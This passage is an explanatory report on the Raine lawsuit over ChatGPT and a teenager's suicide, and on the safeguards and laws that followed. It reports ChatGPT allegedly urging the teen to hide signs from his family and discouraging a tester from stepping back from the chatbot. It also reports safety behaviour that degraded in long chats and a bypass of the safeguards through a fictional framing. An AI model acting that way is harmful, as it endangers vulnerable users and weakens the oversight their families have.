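Raine did not say who would run the tests he demanded, what result would keep a model off the market, or how large the penalties should be.

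Booker also asked whether banning forced arbitration in cases involving AI and minors would help hold companies accountable. Under forced arbitration, a company's terms of service send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Jane Doe had told the senators that Character.AI used such a clause against her family and argued that it owed them at most $100. Raine replied that no company should "hide behind fine print to conceal evidence of harm to children", but did not answer yes or no. Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, answered "Yes, absolutely", saying that arbitration keeps evidence of harm private and sets no precedent for other families. Prinstein said the question was outside his expertise.

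Schiff asked Raine why the crisis referrals had not been enough. Raine said that many long conversations about suicide contained no referrals and that the warnings eventually "stopped appearing altogether". His answer and the count of more than 100 referrals in OpenAI's defence could both be true if most of the referrals came early, and the dated transcripts should show whether they did.

### How the experts' evidence compares

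Raine could speak only about his son, but Torney presented results from tests that Common Sense Media ran with a Stanford Medicine laboratory, using accounts that posed as teenagers. When the testers clearly raised suicide or self-harm with Meta's chatbot, it gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations. Testers look for failures, so ordinary teenagers would not see the same rate, but explicit messages should be the easiest for a safeguard to catch.

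Torney's worst results were for Meta and Character.AI. In his written answers, he put OpenAI among the companies that cooperate most with his organisation's assessments. He also noted that OpenAI's usage policies forbid "unsolicited safety testing", so researchers who check its safeguards without permission break its rules. That is a good argument for Raine's view that the law should require testing, since a company can withdraw voluntary cooperation at any time.

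Torney proposed a broader limit than Raine did on what teenagers may discuss with chatbots, though a less permanent one. He argued that no teenager should use any chatbot for mental health support until the models improve dramatically, which would also rule out conversations about anxiety or eating disorders. He also said that about 7 in 10 teenagers reported using AI chatbots but only 37 percent of their parents knew, which supports Raine's case against relying on parents.

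Prinstein (2025), in *Written Testimony*, explained that teenagers might be especially susceptible because their craving for attention and approval rises at puberty, while the brain regions that control impulses mature only in the mid-twenties. A sycophantic chatbot offers endless approval without the minor conflict through which teenagers learn to deal with people.

This fits the Raines' description of Adam, but the direct evidence on chatbots is limited. Prinstein acknowledged relying partly on preprints and preliminary data. He reported that adolescents who use AI for companionship tend to be lonelier, but lonely teenagers may be more likely to seek it out. The study he cited is an unpublished manuscript on young adults, whom he counts as adolescents until about age 25. He also mentioned research in which AI companions reduced adults' loneliness in the short term.

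On remedies, Prinstein agreed with Raine that developers should carry most of the burden. He wanted independent testing before release and protective settings on by default. He also said companies must change the sycophancy itself, because no parent can turn it off. He did not call for a complete ban on conversations about self-harm. In *Questions for the Record for Mitch Prinstein* (2025), he said a chatbot that detects an acute crisis should immediately give the user direct links to crisis services run by people.

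### Privacy, and teenagers with no one else to tell

Telling parents about a teenager's conversations reveals something the teenager wrote in confidence. Altman raised this in the Carlson interview, where he said he thought it would be "very reasonable" for OpenAI to call the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company cannot reach the parents. He added that this was not yet a final position and would be a real change because users' privacy matters.

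The experts differed on how much parents should see. Prinstein suggested a dashboard with general information, such as a notice that use was much higher than average that week. The Raines might have learned from such a notice that Adam was spending hours on ChatGPT, but not why. Torney wanted parents to be alerted when a child discusses self-harm, and the child to be told what the system monitors. The Raines would have learned far more from those alerts, but a teenager who knows about them may stop confiding or switch to another chatbot. An alert could also make things worse for a child whose parents are the danger.

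Raine did not address these problems. He could fairly point out that OpenAI's software was already scoring Adam's messages, so an alert would have added no new monitoring and only changed who learned about the messages.

He did respond, in effect, to the objection that some teenagers have nobody else to tell, writing that these conversations "come at the expense of real humans who could intervene". That is persuasive for a boy living with parents who say they would have acted, but much less so for a teenager with no such adult, because the chatbot may not be replacing anyone. Prinstein cited emerging research suggesting that young people are more likely to confide in AI than in trusted adults. He meant it as a warning, but it also strengthens the case against flat refusals.

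Torney said the companies make a similar argument to justify their mental health features, claiming that a refusal to engage could itself do harm. He called the argument "false and cynical". It may well be cynical, since companies gain from keeping teenagers talking, but it could still be true. Deciding that would require comparing how teenagers fare after a refusal and after a supportive reply, and Torney offered no such comparison.

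Refusing to give information about methods is easier to defend than refusing to talk at all. Altman told Carlson it would be reasonable to withhold such information from under-age users even when they say they are writing a story, which is the exception Adam had used.

Raine's testimony also suggests that complete silence would be the wrong rule. Hawley asked him about the exchange in which ChatGPT urged Adam not to leave a sign that his family might find. "Had it answered differently, I believe Adam would be here today," Raine said. A better answer would presumably have told Adam to let his family know, but ChatGPT could not have given it without responding to a minor who was talking about suicide. The ban makes more sense if the only reply it allows is one that sends the teenager to a person who can help. Prinstein made a similar point at the hearing, saying that at the first warning signs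 the chatbot should have told the user that they needed to talk to a human.

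## What OpenAI and lawmakers changed afterwards

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI admitted in its post *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations. For example, OpenAI said ChatGPT may correctly mention a hotline when someone first brings up suicide, then give an answer that goes against its safeguards many messages later.

OpenAI wrote that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" as a conversation grows, but did not explain the mechanism. A likely explanation is that a language model writes each reply as a continuation of everything before it. At the start of a chat, little besides its training shapes the reply. Hundreds of messages later, the conversation also contains many of the model's own warm, agreeable replies, and the next one tends to match them. If most of its training examples were short, few of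 them showed refusals late in a conversation.

OpenAI admitted a separate problem with the software that screens content, which sometimes underrated how serious a message was and failed to block it.

### Parental controls and alerts

OpenAI launched parental controls on 29 September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can block ChatGPT at certain hours or turn off its memory. The Raines' theory of harm starts with the memory feature, which is still on by default in most places.

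Linking also turns on alerts. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025), software looks for signs that a teenager may be thinking of self-harm, and trained staff review what it finds. If they see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text and phone notification. By November 2026 the alerts also covered disordered eating and accounts closed over violence, according to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Parents get a short description of the concern but cannot read the chats.

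An alert like this might have warned the Raines, but they thought of ChatGPT as a study tool, and parents who see it that way have little reason to link accounts. Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, though OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does.

Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested the controls in October 2025 and got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. When he wrote about suicide from a linked teenage account, the alert took about a day to arrive. Only one person ran this test, in the first week, but opening a new account takes no technical skill.

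The most detailed outside test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, from October 2026. The institute is part of Common Sense Media, Torney's organisation, which receives funding from OpenAI and other companies it assesses. The institute's testers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parent accounts, then wrote explicitly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for five minutes to an hour, but the parent accounts received no alerts.

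OpenAI objected that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). Newly linked accounts cannot send alerts for about the first three hours. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, but did not say how many.

In separate tests that lasted weeks, the institute did receive four alerts. Two came before OpenAI's August 2026 update for teenagers, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. The other two came after the update, each within an hour of testing on the topic. The institute infers that alerts depend on weeks of troubling history rather than on how serious a message is. But the linking delay could produce the same pattern, because older accounts have had time to finish linking. Only results from new accounts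 linked for more than three hours can distinguish between the two explanations.

Even by OpenAI's account, a parent who links accounts during a crisis may hear nothing for hours. The institute says some mental health apps for teenagers phone a parent within 15 minutes.

### Moving sensitive conversations to other models

In September 2025 OpenAI also began passing some messages to a different model from the one the user chose. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that the system may switch models mid-chat when the conversation touches on "sensitive and emotional topics", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today*. The replacement could be a newer model or a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers.

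A person who wrote to GPT-4o about suicide could therefore get a reply from a safer model, months before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. The switch happens only if the software detects the subject, so a teenager who hints at suicide or presents a question as fiction may not trigger it.

OpenAI then updated the default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reports that the update led to 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of the company's standards. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated grading rated 91 percent of the updated model's replies as meeting those standards, up from 77 percent for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose hard cases for the test, so the model should do better in ordinary chats, but the results depend on standards that OpenAI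 wrote itself.

OpenAI later dealt more directly with danger that builds up slowly by adding "safety summaries" to ChatGPT, notes that carry earlier signs of risk into later replies. They address the Raines' complaint that OpenAI's systems never acted on the accumulating flags. In OpenAI's own tests, safe responses improved by 39 percent in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so they sometimes get details wrong.

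### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI needs to know which users are teenagers to apply its protections for them. On 20 January 2026 it began rolling out age prediction, which estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals it uses, including how long the account has existed, the times of day the person uses it and the age they gave. If the system estimates that the person is under 18, ChatGPT restricts content such as violent roleplay and depictions of self-harm.

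Some adults will get the restrictions by mistake. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, they can remove the restrictions by sending a selfie or government ID to Persona, an outside company that says it deletes the images within seven days. Adults who prefer not to can keep using the teenage version.

Mistaking a teenager for an adult is more dangerous than the reverse. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds, then had testers write like young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. Some testers said they were 13, and ChatGPT acknowledged it, but it didn't move any of the accounts to the teenage version.

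OpenAI says a prediction can take up to two weeks and deliberately relies on several signals (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). A seven-day test therefore can't show that the accounts would never have switched. Until a prediction is made, users get some added protection, but less than known teenagers.

Caution in judging a user's age makes sense when the only clue is their taste in music, but is harder to defend when they have stated their age. The Raines similarly say that ChatGPT's memory held Adam's age but that OpenAI's systems did not act on it.

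### New rules for teenagers

On 18 December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its Model Spec (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025). It tightened them on 18 August 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features. These turn on automatically for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

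Those rules address the Raines' complaint about human-sounding warmth, but ChatGPT does not follow them reliably. The institute ran 168 prompts about relationships and development before and after the launch and found that most replies were functionally the same. When a tester wrote that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to ChatGPT, it replied both before and after the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

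ChatGPT did better at withholding dangerous information, generally refusing to give self-harm methods or eating-restriction plans even when testers disguised the request as schoolwork. This is one of the more encouraging results, because Adam allegedly got past the safeguards with a similar disguise.

It was less reliable at sending people to help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The institute counted how often ChatGPT's replies included various kinds of help, using accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

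| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A crisis hotline, on suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four referrals, comes from the first row, and that figure had barely changed since before the launch. The fall in hotline referrals for suicide and self-harm is more worrying, although the share of replies on those topics that offered some kind of resource stayed at 88 percent. The institute notes that the underlying model may have changed between the two rounds, so the teenage version may not be the cause.

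OpenAI told Fried that its own data show more hotline information reaching under-18s over the period. Both findings could be right, because ChatGPT also gave crisis resources in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about attention-deficit disorder that didn't call for them. Referrals like those would raise OpenAI's total without helping anyone in danger.

Raine wanted OpenAI to ban all conversations about self-harm with minors, and it has not done so. It does now end some conversations that raise serious concern about violence to other people, so it could also automatically end conversations about self-harm, as the family wants.

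### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, almost five months after Raine's Senate testimony. It had tried to retire GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, before the lawsuit, but brought the older model back after complaints from paying users, some of whom preferred its warmth.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had improved in personality and creativity. It did not mention safety as a reason. Given ChatGPT's size, 0.1 percent is probably still several hundred thousand people.

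This is less than the full withdrawal Raine had asked for. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the model remains available through the API, which lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own products. A teenager could still use GPT-4o in another company's app, without ChatGPT's alerts or age prediction.

### California's SB 243

OpenAI made these changes voluntarily and could reverse them. California's SB 243, a law in force since 1 January 2026, requires some safeguards for companion chatbots. The law defines these as AI systems that give "adaptive, human-like responses" and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship across several interactions. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, along with some video-game characters and voice assistants.

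The law probably covers ChatGPT, although it does not name it. The definition depends on what a system can do, so showing that most people use ChatGPT for work would not help OpenAI much. A chatbot with a memory and a friendly manner fits the wording, though OpenAI could argue that lawmakers had products like Character.AI in mind.

A company may offer a companion chatbot only if it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish it. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referrals they made.

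When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

SB 243's referral duty alone would have added little in Adam's case, because ChatGPT was already making referrals. Its duty to prevent harmful content more closely addresses the failures the Raines allege. The law does not require companies to check ages or alert parents.

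OpenAI may already be violating the law on break reminders. The institute's testers in the San Francisco area saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. None appeared in three-hour sessions that testers split across several chats. Whether that violates the law depends on whether several chats in a row count as one "continuing" interaction.

Anyone injured by a violation of the law can sue for a court order, legal fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The Raines cannot sue under it over Adam's death because he died before it took effect.

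### The GUARD Act and the objections to age checks

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October 2025. As introduced, the federal bill would ban companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. Users of any AI chatbot would need an account and have to prove their age with a government ID or another commercially reasonable method. Entering a birth date would not be enough, and companies would have to freeze existing accounts until their owners passed the check.

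Companies could face civil penalties of up to $100,000 per violation. The bill would also make it a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $100,000, to knowingly or recklessly offer a chatbot that encourages suicide or draws minors into sexual conduct.

ChatGPT is less clearly a companion under this bill than under SB 243. The bill covers chatbots "designed to encourage or facilitate" simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy. The Raines say OpenAI designed GPT-4o to foster attachment, which OpenAI would dispute. If ChatGPT fell outside the definition, teenagers could keep using it after an age check.

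The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the bill a surveillance mandate. To identify minors, companies must check adults' ages too, which makes it harder to ask a private question anonymously and creates collections of sensitive documents that can leak. In October 2025, for example, the chat service Discord said a breach at a contractor had exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users.

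The bill's sponsors included limits on collecting and keeping age data, which reduce the risk but do not remove it. They also argue that voluntary measures have failed. Blumenthal said companies had lost any claim to be trusted, and Hawley said Congress had a moral duty to set bright-line rules. The 2026 age-prediction test gives their argument some support, because the less intrusive method missed users who said they were 13.

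Another problem with bans is that they take away useful tools along with dangerous ones. On the day he signed SB 243, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, saying it could unintentionally lead to a total ban on minors using these products.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

On 11 September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to hand over information about their chatbots. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they make money from engagement, what they tell parents, how they enforce age limits and what they do with personal data.

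The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The answers could lead to enforcement, but such studies usually end in a report and can take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its findings in September 2024.

The Raines would benefit most from answers on what OpenAI knew about harm and when. Companies can ask the FTC to keep such material confidential, so the family may get it sooner through discovery in their own lawsuit.

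### Did these changes follow from the Raine case?

State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, about three months before Adam died and seven months before the lawsuit. Megan Garcia campaigned for it. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that the bill had gained momentum after Adam's death, so the case may have helped it pass.

The FTC issued its orders 16 days after the lawsuit was filed, but its announcement did not cite the lawsuit, and most of the companies that received orders were not part of the case. Reuters had also reported in August that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. The orders are at least as consistent with wider concern about chatbots and children as with a response to this one case.

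The link to the GUARD Act is stronger. Hawley introduced it exactly six weeks after the Senate hearing. But two of the three parents who testified there spoke about Character.AI, and its ban on AI companions fits their cases better than a case involving a chatbot used for homework help.

OpenAI's own changes are the most closely connected to the case. In its August post, OpenAI said it had planned to share more after its next major update, but "recent heartbreaking cases" had persuaded it to write sooner. It did not name Adam. Publicity about his death and others seems to have affected OpenAI's timing, but some of the work had already begun. GPT-5, which OpenAI said gave fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, came out before the Raines sued.

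The table compares the main demands of the family with ChatGPT's present features and with SB 243, assuming that the law covers ChatGPT.

| What the family wants | ChatGPT in late 2026 | SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Age verification for everyone | Voluntary: age prediction, with ID or selfie checks for some adults | Absent |
| Parental consent and controls | Voluntary controls on linked accounts; sign-up does not verify consent | Absent |
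| Ending chats about self-harm | Absent | Absent; a protocol against harmful content is required |
| Alerts to parents | Voluntary, on linked accounts only | Absent |
| Warnings about dependence | Voluntary break reminders | Break reminders required for known minors |
| Quarterly independent audits | Absent | Absent; yearly reports required from July 2027 |
| Withdrawal of GPT-4o | Voluntary: gone from ChatGPT, still sold to developers | Absent |
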